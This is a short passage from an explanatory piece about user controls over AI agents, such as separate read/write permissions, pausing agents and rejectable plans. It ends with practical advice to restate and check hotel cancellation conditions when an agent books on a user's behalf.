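Some of the features already exist. Muse lets users grant read and write access separately, while a user who connects Gmail to ChatGPT has to rely on OpenAI's own setting to stop it from sending email. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* says users can pause a Dot at any time. Claude Code shows people a plan they can reject.

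Other features are further away. The approval card that takes its details from the real action is still a research prototype and leaves out the cancellation terms. Wang and colleagues have shown that software can preserve a user's conditions through a long task, but she has no easy way to tell whether her own agent does this. Until she can, she should repeat "refundable rooms only" when she accepts the dates, and check the cancellation terms on the hotel's page before she pays.
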